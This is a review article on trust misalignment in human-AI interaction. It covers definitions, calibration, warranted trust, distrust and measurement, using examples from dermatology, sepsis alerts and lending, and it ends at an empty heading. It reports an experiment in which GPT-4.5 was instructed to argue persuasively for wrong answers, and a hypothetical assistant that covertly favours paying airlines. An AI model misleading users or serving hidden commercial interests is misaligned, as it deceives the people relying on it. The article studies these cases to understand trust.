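# Trust misalignment in human-AI interaction: definitions, causes and consequences for high-stakes decisions

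## Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trust misalignment is a mismatch between how much people trust an artificial intelligence (AI) system and how trustworthy it is. A person can trust a system too much, too little, or about the right amount but for reasons unrelated to how well it works. Psychologists and engineers have studied the problem since the 1980s, at first in factories and cockpits. It now also arises in hospitals, courts, cars and armed forces, where people make decisions with advice from a machine.

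A dermatologist may suspect that a mole is melanoma, a skin cancer that can kill once it spreads, when image-recognition software has labelled it benign. The dermatologist must then either send the patient home or remove the mole for laboratory examination. In *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) single out this kind of conflict between a system's recommendation and a clinician's own view as especially difficult for medicine.

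Researchers call the dermatologist the trustor and the software the trustee. The task is telling melanoma from harmless moles in this kind of patient, defined this narrowly because skill at one task is little evidence of skill at another. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) makes the same point about employees: a firm may trust someone with technical analysis but not with a call to an important customer. For the dermatologist, missing a melanoma, which can be fatal, is much worse than a needless excision, which leaves the patient with a scar and a laboratory fee.

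### Four things that go by the name of trust

Actual trustworthiness is how well the software in fact serves the dermatologist's goals on this task, so it depends on the user and the task as well as the software. Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025), in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, distinguish it from the plain facts about a system, such as its accuracy on a given set of images. On their account, trustworthiness is how well those facts meet a particular person's needs. A novice might consider a diagnostic system with 85% accuracy trustworthy because it beats the novice's own judgement, while an expert might require 95%. The facts can also differ from patient to patient. In another of their examples, two people both want 90% accuracy on melanoma from a system that reaches 95% on light skin and 80% on dark skin, so the same system meets the standard for one of them but not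 the other.

Nobody can observe actual trustworthiness directly, in part because tests cover only a sample of the cases a system will meet. The dermatologist has only perceived trustworthiness, an estimate based on cues such as past results, a colleague's remark or the look of the screen.

Trust is a person's willingness to depend on a system when the outcome is uncertain and matters to them. It is an attitude that usually follows the person's estimate of how reliable the system is, but the two are distinct. Two dermatologists could agree on how often an AI system is right and still differ in how willing they are to depend on it, since some people trust more readily than others. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, note that people's ratings of an AI system's ability do not perfectly match their ratings of trust in it.

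Reliance is acting on the system's output. Here it would mean sending the patient home.

### How they come apart

In what Everett and colleagues describe as the classic model, a system's actual trustworthiness shapes people's estimate of it, that estimate produces trust, and trust produces reliance. They add that this is far from a rule, and each of these steps can fail.

A system's actual trustworthiness can change even when its software doesn't. The Epic Sepsis Model is a widely used program that warns hospital staff of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Piatek, in *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, reports that the model's alerts jumped when the pandemic began, even though the hospitals had fewer patients after cancelling elective surgery. This doesn't prove that the model got worse, since the additional alerts may have been correct. But the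 patients had changed, so a nurse who had formed an opinion of the model in 2019 had based it on different conditions. People's estimates of a system's trustworthiness can also change when its abilities don't. Designers can give any system a human-like manner, and Schlicker and colleagues point to evidence that people trust such systems more.

Trust does not guarantee reliance either. The review *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) mentions operators who trust a machine and intend to use it but have no time to engage it, or who find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. High stakes can have a similar effect. The dermatologist may think well of the software and still cut the mole out because a mistake would be too harmful, in which case the decision does not show distrust.

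The reverse case, reliance without trust, is probably more worrying in a hospital. A doctor with a full waiting room may accept the software's label because there is no time to form a separate view. Schlicker and colleagues warn that this behaviour looks like trust but comes from time pressure or from going along with the group. Workplace rules can produce it too. *Nurses vs. AI* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2023) relays the account of Melissa Beebe, an oncology nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento. An alert flagged a patient of Beebe's as having sepsis. Beebe was sure that the alert was wrong and that the algorithm had not allowed for the patient's leukaemia. Hospital rules required nurses to follow the sepsis protocol unless a physician approved an exception, and Beebe said that a mistaken override could have brought disciplinary action. So Beebe drew the blood, despite the risk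 of infection and the added cost to the patient. This is only one nurse's account, but it shows complete reliance on an alert that the nurse did not trust at all.

Mayer and colleagues had described a similar case among people. An employee may cooperate with a colleague he distrusts because a powerful manager would punish the colleague for any harm. They argue that the manager has removed the risk, so the employee does not need to trust the colleague. Beebe's situation differed because the patient still bore a risk, and the rule had only made refusal the dangerous choice for the nurse.

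People also rely on AI without trusting it when nobody is pressing them to. In a cross-cultural preprint cited by Everett and colleagues, participants said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, yet changed their judgements by similar amounts on the advice of either. The questionnaire may have missed part of their attitude, or advice may sway people whatever they think of its source; the result alone doesn't show which. Either way, logs showing that staff accept most of a system's recommendations are weak evidence that they trust it, and surveys in which staff say they trust it are weak evidence of how they will act when busy.

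### From the factory floor to a definition

The engineer Thomas Sheridan suggested in the 1970s that trust might govern how people deal with automation much as it governs how they deal with each other. Building on this idea in 1987, Bonnie Muir advised designers to help users see how well a machine works and to make its limits plain, so that expectations stay realistic. Muir also advised them to give the human clear authority over which jobs the machine does, and to find and correct the particular beliefs that lead a user to trust the machine too much or too little. In Muir's later experiments, operators of a simulated industrial process based their trust ratings mainly on how competent the automation seemed. Any sign of incompetence lowered their trust, even when it didn't affect the system's overall performance.

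Most researchers now start from a definition that comes from management studies. Mayer and colleagues defined trust as one party's willingness "to be vulnerable to the actions of another party". The trustor expects the other party to do something that matters, and accepts being vulnerable whether or not they can monitor or control that party. This vulnerability distinguishes trust from prediction. For example, a boss who always punishes people for bringing bad news is predictable, but employees would not trust that boss with bad news.

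They also proposed three grounds on which people judge someone trustworthy. Ability is skill within a specific domain. Benevolence is the wish to do good to the trustor for reasons other than profit. Integrity is adherence to principles that the trustor finds acceptable. These can vary separately. In their example, a mentor may be highly able and scrupulously honest but have no attachment to the junior employee. The employee would then be unwise to confess a mistake, since the mentor might use the confession in the company's interest.

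Parasuraman and Riley (1997) described four ways people deal with automation, including use, misuse and disuse. *Use* is an operator's voluntary choice to turn automation on or off. *Misuse* is over-reliance, which leads to poor monitoring or biased decisions. *Disuse* is neglect of automation that could have helped, and they traced much of it to false alarms. Designers often set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the danger is. If a condition affects one patient in a thousand, an alarm that catches every case but also goes off for 5% of healthy patients will produce about fifty false alarms for each true one, and staff will learn to ignore it.

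Their fourth term, *abuse*, refers to designers and managers automating a job without due regard for how this affects the people who work alongside the machine. Those people are left with whatever tasks are not automated. Abuse can cause both misuse and disuse, so relying on automation too much or too little is not necessarily the operator's fault.

Lee and See brought the two lines of work together. Their review opens with pilots who failed to take over as an autopilot crashed their Airbus A320, and with the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who, after the navigation system malfunctioned, let the ship drift off course until it ran aground. It contrasts them with paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost their benefits. Lee and See defined trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve ..." when the situation is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable.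 This attitude is slightly further from action than Mayer's "willingness", since Lee and See place trust before any intention to rely. Both definitions separate trust from the act of relying, a distinction that is central to the hospital cases.

For machines, they replaced the three grounds as follows.

| Grounds for trusting a person (Mayer and colleagues) | Grounds for trusting automation (Lee and See) | What the dermatologist would want to know |
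|---|---|---|
| Ability | Performance: what the automation does, and how reliably | How often is the software right about moles like this one? |
| Integrity | Process: how it works, and whether its algorithms suit the situation | Is it responding to the mole, or to the lighting in the photograph? |
| Benevolence | Purpose: why its designers built it, and whether this use falls within their intent | Did they build it for clinical diagnosis, or as a phone app for the curious? |

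The last row is the least exact translation. A mole classifier can't have goodwill as a mentor can, so "purpose" refers to the good intentions of the people who made it. Lee and See add that whether users take those intentions into account will often depend on whether anyone has told them what the designers intended.

### What language models changed

The machines in this early work each had a narrow job. A general-purpose language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can draft a letter and then comment on a biopsy report in the same window and tone. Everett and colleagues argue that asking whether people trust AI only makes sense as "Trust which AI to do what?" Naming a general-purpose model answers very little of that question, because its actual trustworthiness can differ between requests.

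Two of Lee and See's three grounds for trust, purpose and process, also give a user less useful information. If the designers meant the model for nearly everything, knowing their purpose hardly helps the dermatologist decide whether it can judge a mole. Process is even harder to use as a guide. *Explicating the trust process for effective human interaction with artificial intelligence* (2025), from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, explains that a deep neural network, the type of program on which language models run, passes its input through so many weighted connections that a person could not make sense of them all even with a full list. The remaining ground is performance, which the user would have to learn task by task.

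Everett and colleagues distinguish trust in a system's performance from moral trust, which concerns whether the system seems ethical and sincere. Older work could mostly ignore moral trust because sincerity hardly came up with early algorithms, but it does come up with chatbots, which have a reputation for "lying" when they produce false statements. A meta-analysis that they cite found that performance predicted trust in all five categories of AI it covered, but less strongly for chatbots and social robots than for general algorithms and automated vehicles. People seem to judge a conversational system partly as they would judge a person, on grounds that may have no bearing on whether its answers are correct.

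Some philosophers think it is a mistake to speak of trusting machines. Trust depends on goodwill or on answering to commitments, they argue, and a machine has neither, so people can only rely on AI as they rely on a chair. Everett and colleagues reply that this may well be right about machines but still leaves open how people treat them. In one preprint, participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" and unnatural to say "I trust the moon". A second reason to keep the word, or at least some word, is that people act on AI output for different reasons. One nurse may follow an alert because it seems sound and another because the rules require it, and the two will behave differently as soon as the rules change. If trust meant only acting on the output, it would not distinguish between them.

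### High stakes and the human who decides

A decision is high-stakes when an error causes serious harm that is hard to reverse. *Trust and Etiquette in High-Criticality Automated Systems* applies a similar test to working relationships with machines: whether failure can be catastrophic in lives, money or both. Reversibility is part of the definition because it distinguishes lasting harm, such as the spread of a melanoma, from temporary problems, such as an evening wasted on a bad film recommendation or a bank card wrongly blocked.

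In high-stakes decisions, the AI usually advises and a human decides. The human is supposed to catch the AI's errors and answer for the outcome. This arrangement also reassures the public. Cambridge Judge Business School (2026) describes research suggesting that people may react worse to hospital AI when they see no substantial involvement by physicians, and that hospitals may therefore do well to present AI as part of a collaborative clinical process. This advice is about patients' confidence, which a visible doctor can increase whether or not the doctor catches any errors.

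To catch wrong advice from an AI system, a person needs some way of telling that it is wrong and the power to act on that judgment. The second requirement is easy to overlook. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1374* records a nurse's account from St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, where an AI system flagged an older woman for sepsis and the protocol called for intravenous fluids. The nurse had examined the patient and found a dialysis catheter, a sign that extra fluid might end up in her lungs. By the nurse's account, the charge nurse insisted on following the alert anyway, and a clinician had to intervene to prevent the treatment. At UC Davis, Beebe would have needed a physician's approval to overrule the AI, which the dermatologist can do alone.

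## What counts as misaligned trust

The standard account of misaligned trust covers only how much people trust a system. They overtrust it if they trust it more than it deserves, and undertrust it if they trust it less. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (Haritz, Krone and Liebig, 2026) still starts from this comparison, more than twenty years after Lee and See set it out.

*A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2024) found no single accepted definition of appropriate trust and several related terms, such as warranted, justified and meaningful trust. Some of the confusion is old. In 1994, Bauhs and Cooke presented an early study that defined "trust calibration" by how people's reliance on a system related to the system's reliability, so a term about trust described behaviour. Yet Mehrotra and colleagues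 report that, in the same study, information about an expert system helped people judge its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See plot a person's trust in a system against the system's capability, with trust on the vertical axis. *Calibration* is how close trust comes to the diagonal, where the two match. A dermatologist who treats mole-reading software as nearly infallible, when it misses one melanoma in five, is well above the line. For points below the line, "undertrust" is a safer word than Lee and See's "distrust", because a person can trust a good system too little without believing that it will fail.

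*Resolution* is how finely a person's trust separates better systems from worse ones. Suppose a clinic tries three programs that classify 60%, 75% and 90% of moles correctly, and a dermatologist's trust in them, on the same scale, is 73, 75 and 77. The dermatologist's average trust matches the programs' average accuracy, but the dermatologist overtrusts the worst program, undertrusts the best one, and would have little preference about which one the clinic bought.

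*Specificity* is whether a person trusts the right part of a system at the right time. Mole software might also measure whether a mole has grown between two photographs, and do this badly. A dermatologist who trusts all of the software equally would then trust the growth measurements too much, which is a failure of functional specificity. Temporal specificity fails when trust lags behind a change in the system's capability. If the clinic replaces its camera and the software misreads the new images, a dermatologist who judges the software by its long-run average accuracy will trust it as much as before.

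A trusting disposition is not in itself a fault. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman that used a questionnaire about complacency towards automation. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, people with high complacency scores detected 53.4% of its failures, compared with 18.7% for people with low scores. Lee and See tentatively suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a system can do.

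### Trust with the right cause

Haritz and colleagues classify blind acceptance of a perfectly safe system as overtrust. This makes no sense if overtrust only means trusting a system more than its safety warrants, because nobody can trust a perfectly safe system too much. Blind acceptance seems wrong because the person would have accepted a dangerous system just as readily.

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi et al., 2020) defines trust as *warranted* only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. In the paper's example, a company with a large budget can afford both a good model and good designers, so polished interfaces and accurate models tend to occur together, but the interface does not make the model accurate. If a user trusts a program because of its interface, that trust would remain even if someone ruined the model's predictions. Such trust is unwarranted even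 if the model is excellent and never fails the user.

They also propose a way to test for this:

1. Measure how much people trust the system.
2. Change how well it really works, by handicapping it, improving it or swapping in a source that is always right.
3. Measure trust again.

The more users' trust changes when researchers alter a system's reliability, the more of that trust was warranted. This test suits a laboratory better than a hospital, where researchers may not damage a diagnostic system to see whether the doctors notice. It also takes time, because a dermatologist who learns of the software's mistakes from biopsy reports cannot adjust their trust until the reports arrive.

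People can meet the condition by understanding how a system reasons and finding the reasoning sound, or by relying on its record, which includes test results and the opinion of experts who have examined it. People with no technical knowledge can rely on the record, but only if every step connecting the system's performance to their trust is reliable. If a dermatologist trusts the software because a regulator approved it, and the maker then changes the model without a new review, the dermatologist's trust would no longer respond to a fall in accuracy. Although nothing about the dermatologist had changed, the trust would no longer be warranted by the causal test.

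Jacovi and colleagues add that trusting a system always means trusting it to keep to a particular "contract", a stated expectation about what it will do, and that anyone discussing trust should specify the contract. Even the contract "the model is correct" is ambiguous. A credit-scoring model that chooses between two answers and is right half the time is no better overall than a coin toss, but it may be mostly right about one group of applicants and mostly wrong about another. A loan officer who knows this can sensibly trust it for the group it gets right. The officer benefits from a way to tell good answers from bad ones, which overall accuracy does not provide.

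### Eight ways to trust or distrust

In *Misplaced Trust and Distrust*, philosophers of medicine Starke and Ienca (2022) apply to trust the traditional view that a true belief must also be justified to count as knowledge. They classify cases by whether the system is trustworthy, whether the person trusts or distrusts it, and whether the person has a good reason. Of the eight possible combinations, they approve only of trusting a trustworthy system for a good reason and distrusting an untrustworthy one for a good reason.

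| The system is | The person | Reason, adapted from Starke and Ienca's examples | Well placed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy | Trusts it | It has a good record and a regulator's approval | Yes |
| Trustworthy | Trusts it | It is convenient to use | No |
| Untrustworthy | Trusts it | Its advice for one patient matched the medical guidelines | No |
| Untrustworthy | Trusts it | Its makers advertise aggressively | No |
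| Trustworthy | Distrusts it | It once gave dangerous, untypical advice | No |
| Trustworthy | Distrusts it | The user believes an antisemitic conspiracy theory about the company's chief executive | No |
| Untrustworthy | Distrusts it | Its makers trained it only on populations other than the patient's | Yes |
| Untrustworthy | Distrusts it | The user imagines that the chief executive belongs to a secret cabal | No |

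Two of the failures occur when someone judges one output correctly and then extends that judgement to the whole system. A doctor may see that a cancer program's advice for one patient agrees with the guidelines and so trust its advice for the next, although one good recommendation is poor evidence about another. A doctor may also rightly refuse a dangerous recommendation from a good system, but then ignore the system from then on and lose the benefit of its good advice. Both errors are close to what Lee and See mean by poor specificity.

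The patient in the row about convenience trusts a good system and gets the right drug, so this case is harder to accept as a failure. Starke and Ienca argue that someone who trusts without scrutiny is likely to trust a bad system in the same way, with possibly devastating results. They would therefore judge the general practice rather than the one good outcome.

This argument is about risk, and it applies because makers update their systems and people use more than one. The habit would never harm a patient who only ever used this one system if the system never changed. Suppose two dermatologists trust the same software equally, and at the right level, one because she has compared its labels with 200 biopsy reports and the other because he likes the screen. A survey of their trust on a single day would show no difference. If an update then makes the software worse, the dermatologist who reads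 the biopsy reports has a chance of noticing.

Trust that is right only by luck seems to count as misaligned trust, though of a milder kind. It leaves the person exposed to later errors, whereas trust in a bad system endangers patients now. The standard for a good reason to trust should not be too high, because few patients could evaluate a model themselves. Starke and Ienca accept that a patient may rely on a regulator's approval if it is based on suitable trials.

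### Whose interests the system serves

Users depend on an AI assistant to serve their interests as well as to be accurate. *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* (Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, 2024) describes a user who thinks of an assistant as something like a trusted friend who books holidays to suit the user's tastes. In fact, the assistant's developers have designed it to favour airlines and hotels that paid for privileged access. Every booking may go through without problems, and the user is right about the assistant's skill, but they are mistaken about whose interests the bookings serve.

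The authors, who work at Google DeepMind and Google Research, therefore distinguish trust in *competence*, the belief that something can do its job, from trust in *alignment*, the belief that it fits the user's values and interests. Users can direct either kind at the assistant or at the company behind it, and each combination can fail separately:

- **Competence of the assistant.** Marketing may lead users to overestimate it. Users who knew an older version may underestimate it after an update that lets it make payments, for example.
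- **Competence of the developer.** Users may wrongly assume that the company knows how to make the product safe. Manzini and colleagues think that research on trust often neglects this mistake.
- **Alignment of the assistant.** A company might train a medical assistant on posts from a forum where laypeople discuss their illnesses. The advice could sound compelling and be unsafe, without anyone having intended it.
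- **Alignment of the developer.** The paid holiday bookings belong here, since the assistant does exactly what its makers want.

A test that counted only successful bookings would miss the last problem, and a careful user might miss it too. Manzini and colleagues distinguish trust that is reasonable on the available evidence from trust in something that is actually trustworthy. If the company hides the payments, a user may have good evidence and still have misaligned trust, through no fault of their own. This possibility is easy to overlook in the eight-case table, where misplaced trust can look like the user's failure.

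It also affects the remedy. Some philosophers whom Manzini and colleagues draw on argue that when one party cannot see the other's motives, and their interests may legitimately conflict, the relationship should rest on outside guarantees such as laws and certification. The holiday customer would gain more from a rule forcing the company to disclose the payments than from advice to trust more carefully.

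### Whether machines can be trusted at all

All of this assumes that "trust" is the right word, which the philosophers who compare AI to a chair deny. Hatherley's *Limits of Trust in Medical AI* contrasts two men. Stan, a burglar, has watched Jane leave home at nine every Monday for a month and is counting on her to do so again. Brendan is chronically ill and is counting on Dr Smith, his doctor of 15 years, to relieve his pain. Both men rely on somebody, but it would be strange to say that Stan trusts Jane.

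Brendan believes that Dr Smith wishes him well, and that she ought to try to help him and would deserve blame if she didn't. Stan believes neither of these things about Jane. Philosophers disagree about which of these beliefs trust requires, but Hatherley argues that neither makes sense about an AI system. Trusting an AI system would be like trusting the sun to rise, so Hatherley prefers the term "reliable AI".

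*Intentional machines*, a defence of trust in medical AI, separates the claim that people *cannot* trust AI from the claim that they *should* not, because doing so is dangerous. Mainz disputes the first claim, arguing that at least one philosophical account of trust between agents allows medical AI to be trustworthy. The second claim is partly about responsibility. The philosopher Mark Ryan worries that if people speak of trusting the machine, the people who built it may escape blame.

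*Trust in medical artificial intelligence* (Nickel, 2022) tries to define trust so that it can apply to AI while still holding the builders responsible. It says that to trust is to give someone or something *discretionary authority*, the authority to settle a question that no fixed rule settles in advance. For example, a doctor who used to decide whether a frail patient should have a treatment by looking at a little data and at the patient now decides largely by a colour-coded risk score. The doctor has handed some discretion to the score, partly because of a belief about what it ought to do as well as a prediction of what it will do. A doctor who uses the score only because there is no alternative does not trust it. The machine cannot owe the doctor anything, but the people who built and installed it invited the doctor's trust, so they owe the doctor a score that does its job. Nickel leaves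 open the possibility that trust in the machine is really trust in these people.

Andrea Ferrario and colleagues require less for something to count as trust. In their layered account, as Starke and Ienca summarise it, *simple trust* is a willingness to rely on something without thinking about whether it is reliable. *Reflective trust* means handing over a decision only after assessing how reliable the system is at the task. *Paradigmatic trust* means continuing to rely on the system without reassessing it, once experience has confirmed the first assessment. In *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, Ferrario and Loi use a related account called "trust as anti-monitoring", in which trusting something roughly means no longer monitoring it.

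Nickel objects that simple trust leaves doctors with only themselves to blame when it goes wrong, because it involves no expectation of the system or its makers. This seems a fair objection to the layers as a theory of responsibility, but they are useful for finding misaligned trust, partly because other people can observe whether a doctor still checks. They also suggest where misalignment starts, since simple trust involves no assessment of the system, and paradigmatic trust can continue after the assessment behind it no longer holds, for instance when the system changes. Both sides could accept that a doctor can depend on a machine too much, and their dispute is mainly about who should answer for the harm.

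### Decisions without a right answer

Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, criticize the comparison between trust and trustworthiness rather than the choice of word. They describe a hiker at a fork in the trail, in heavy fog, with a thunderstorm approaching. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is true. The hiker takes it, but the path has no trees for shelter. The storm gets worse, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and injures their head.

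The hiker's trust hardly shows whether the hiker decided well, even though it was sound by the usual measure because the tool gave a correct answer and the hiker followed it. Waiting for the fog to clear, turning back or calling a more experienced hiker might have been better. Benk and Sokol argue that trust calibration rests on three assumptions that fail here. The first is that there is a known right answer, which is true for "which path is shorter" but not for "which path will keep me safe". The second is that people's goals are fixed, but people often work out what they want while deciding, and the advice itself may change what they want. The third is that the options are fixed, but much of the difficulty is in working out what they are.

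Benk and Sokol borrow a distinction from decision theory between *small-world* problems, such as a bet on a die, where someone can list all the possible states and outcomes, and *large-world* problems, where nobody can. Researchers developed trust calibration for operators of industrial machines, and Benk and Sokol object that others have since applied it to medicine, law enforcement and investment without checking whether it fits. They see following an AI tool as only one way to deal with uncertainty. A tool could help a hiker more, they argue, by prompting the hiker to ask what matters on this walk.

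The best reply uses Jacovi and colleagues' contracts. The hiker had good grounds to trust the tool to find the shorter path, but was wrong to rely on it to decide which path to take. The case is therefore a familiar failure of specificity, and no longer counts against comparing trust with trustworthiness. A clear statement of what the tool had compared might have prevented the mistake. Many high-stakes decisions also contain a small-world part. For example, a biopsy can usually show whether a mole is melanoma, even if no test can determine how much treatment a very old patient should accept.

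The reply doesn't cover a hiker who has not thought about shelter and so won't know to ask for a contract that includes it, and no contract helps much if the tool's advice changes what the hiker wants. Other researchers have proposed a stricter mathematical treatment of reliance, but Benk and Sokol point out that it assumes someone can already say how good or bad each outcome would be. They do not claim that trust is irrelevant, and they admit that their own alternative, judging a decision by how the person made it, is counterintuitive. Most people would find it absurd to call the hiker's choice a success. Their objection is most convincing as a limit on calibration, which works for questions that someone can eventually check.

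### Healthy distrust

If trust can be too high, distrust must sometimes be right, and the eight-case table allows for this when the system is bad. In *Healthy distrust in AI systems*, Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025) also defend distrust of systems that pass every test. Their example is a program, certified by independent agencies, that estimates a person's future risk of many illnesses. A health insurer uses it to raise premiums or refuse cover. A customer may still have good reason for distrust, because the insurer profits when the program overestimates the risk. The customer distrusts this use of the program more than the program itself.

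The definitions already given cover much of this. If trustworthiness means serving a particular person's goals, the same program can be trustworthy for the insurer but not for the customer, whose distrust is then accurate. In Manzini and colleagues' terms, that distrust concerns the company's alignment. Paaßen and colleagues stress that distrust can also exist alongside trust. For example, the customer may believe that the program predicts illness well and still object to what the insurer does with the prediction.

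Other parts are harder to fit. Paaßen and colleagues think the distrust may be justified even if the insurer does not overcharge anyone. The customer would then have a good reason but a wrong conclusion about the premiums, roughly the reverse of the holiday customer's case. They also include an unease that people feel before they can give reasons for it, and a wish to assert one's autonomy against automation. Both deserve consideration, but an observer would find it difficult to tell such unease from prejudice against a useful machine. Paaßen and colleagues accept that healthy distrust may delay helpful systems, and argue that the record of discrimination and surveillance makes some delay worthwhile.

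Distrust also has drawbacks for the person who distrusts. Psychologists have found that a distrustful frame of mind helps people in unusual situations, where routine strategies fail, but also makes them more likely to reject correct information. Distrust also needs a basis. A doctor can distrust a diagnosis because they trust their own experience with that disease, but many people who face an AI system have no such experience. Paaßen and colleagues note that even those who do may have to go along with the system, as the nurse Melissa Beebe had to with the sepsis alert.

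### People wrongly classed as untrustworthy

The insurer uses the program to decide how much risk to take on the customer, who never chose to depend on it. Lenders, welfare offices and employers do the same when they use AI to predict who will repay, cheat or waste time. Knowles, Richards and colleagues (2022), in *Humble Machines*, call such systems "distrustful" when they turn away too many honest people. The term describes how the owners set up the software, not any feelings it has.

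A lender can err by lending to someone who defaults or by refusing someone who would have repaid. Let *p* be the probability that an applicant would repay, *D* the harm of a default and *R* the harm of a wrong refusal. Lending has an expected harm of (1 − *p*) × *D*, and refusing has an expected harm of *p* × *R*. Lending therefore has the lower expected harm only when *p* is greater than *D* / (*D* + *R*). If the lender treats both mistakes as equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If it counts a default as nine times worse, the threshold is 90%, and it will refuse applicants who have an 85% chance of repaying. The lender can easily set *R* too low, because defaults appear in its accounts while most of the harm of a wrong refusal falls on the applicant.

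Knowles and colleagues argue that strict thresholds make weak and irrelevant signals matter more. For example, a missing signature on a form becomes evidence of bad faith. Mistaken beliefs about people add to the problem, because officials who expect widespread fraud will take many rejections as proof that the system works.

In Indiana, an automated system for deciding welfare claims wrongly removed thousands of people from benefits, with notices citing a "failure to cooperate in establishing eligibility". Some could then no longer afford food or life-saving treatment. In the Netherlands, a self-learning system for childcare benefits led officials to wrongly penalise many families for fraud. The British Post Office made a similar mistake with ordinary accounting software, not AI. From 2000 the software reported shortfalls at some branches, and the Post Office assumed that the branch managers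 had stolen the money. More than 700 were prosecuted before the software was found to be faulty. The Post Office wrongly distrusted its managers because it trusted the software too much.

Knowles and colleagues suggest that experiences like these help explain why much of the public distrusts AI even where it outperforms human decision makers. In their theory, which they have not tested, people reasonably fear that a system will misjudge them. Wrongly refusing someone is an unusually hard error to correct. A lender learns of its bad loans when borrowers default, but an applicant it refuses gets no chance to show that they would have repaid.

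## Measuring the mismatch and its cost

Researchers who want to know whether people trust an AI system too much often start by asking them. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) uses a typical questionnaire, in which people rate statements such as "I trust the AI" and "I can depend on the AI" on a seven-point scale. These ratings are easy to collect, and asking people is a reasonable way to measure an attitude like trust. But a rating alone can't show whether someone trusts a system too much, because no level of accuracy corresponds to a five out of seven. People also often act differently from what their ratings suggest.

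### What people say and what they do

*Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) surveys 96 studies that tried to match people's trust to a system's abilities. In the most common design, one group uses a reliable system, another uses an unreliable one, and the researchers check whether the first group reports more trust. If it does, people's trust reflects some of the difference between the systems, which Lee and See call resolution. But their trust may still be badly calibrated, since both groups could trust their system too much.

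Some researchers avoid this problem by working out what a well-informed person would do and measuring how far participants depart from it. Wischnewski and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants searched images for dangerous vehicles and could hand any image to an automated aid. Participants earned credit for speed and accuracy, so the researchers could define the best number of images to hand over and treat anything above it as overtrust. However, some participants may have handed over images only to save effort, so the method can't show that trust was the cause.

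The most widely used trust questionnaire, which dates from 2000, may combine two different things in its single score. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski and Brühlmann, 2024) tested it on 1,485 people who had watched trustworthy and untrustworthy AI systems at work. Their answers fitted two scores, one for trust and one for distrust, better than the single score its designers had proposed. A single score could therefore hide the fact that someone trusts a system in one respect and distrusts it in another, like the insurance customer who believes a program's predictions but objects to their use.

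Many studies have compared people's trust ratings with how often they follow the AI. Researchers usually report this relationship as a correlation, *r*, which is 0 when ratings don't predict behaviour at all and 1 when they predict it perfectly. Patton and Wickens (2024) reviewed this literature in *The relationship of trust and dependence* and found that the correlation across people was quite low on average. In *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, people's scores for trust in AI did not correlate with how far they followed a face-recognition system.

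The link is stronger in some studies. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), *r* was 0.425, so people's ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often they followed the AI (*r*² = 0.18). *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* also cites one study that found a strong relationship, and others where trust and reliance diverged so much that one team called it a "trust reliance paradox".

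Part of the disagreement may come from the questions asked. *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* compares three questionnaires on 146 people whose first decision differed from the AI's. Answers to questions about trust in AI health advice had a correlation of 0.35 with following it, compared with 0.24 for a general survey on automated systems and 0.07 for a questionnaire on people's general readiness to trust. Ratings seem to predict behaviour better when they concern the specific advice a person is given. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) asks people for a rating after every decision, on the hypothesis that it will predict how they treat the next piece of advice.

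Trust can affect reliance even when the two are only weakly correlated across people. Someone who loses trust in a program may rely on it less than before but still more than a colleague who was cautious from the start.

The gap between ratings and behaviour is easiest to see when a system fails repeatedly. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had students answer questions on science, logic and probability, then discuss five of them with GPT-4.5, an OpenAI language model since withdrawn. The researchers had instructed the model to argue for particular answers. For one group, it argued for the wrong answer in each of the first four conversations, and the students saw the correct answer after each. At the end, these students rated how likely they would be to follow its advice in a real situation at 2.5 out of 7, yet 61%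 had adopted its answer in the fifth conversation.

However, the students had felt very unsure about the fifth question, and the researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance. In a later experiment, Jones and colleagues used questions that participants had answered correctly and confidently. The always-wrong advisor talked 21% of participants out of the right answer if they had seen the correct answers to earlier questions, and 48% if they hadn't. Without that feedback, an advisor with a perfect record was no more persuasive than the always-wrong one. So people can adjust their reliance on a system to match its record, but only if they learn what that record is.

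Trust ratings may also fall faster than reliance. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026) reviewed six studies in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*. In the only study that deliberately exposed people to AI errors, stated trust fell more than reliance did. Similarly, participants in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, most of them nurses, reported less trust in wrong recommendations but still accepted half of them. A survey after an incident could therefore suggest that staff have become more careful when their behavior has hardly changed.

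Even a questionnaire that predicted behaviour perfectly would only show how often people accept advice. Accepting 80% of a system's recommendations can be excellent or dangerous, depending on whether the accepted recommendations are the correct ones.

### Three views of appropriate reliance

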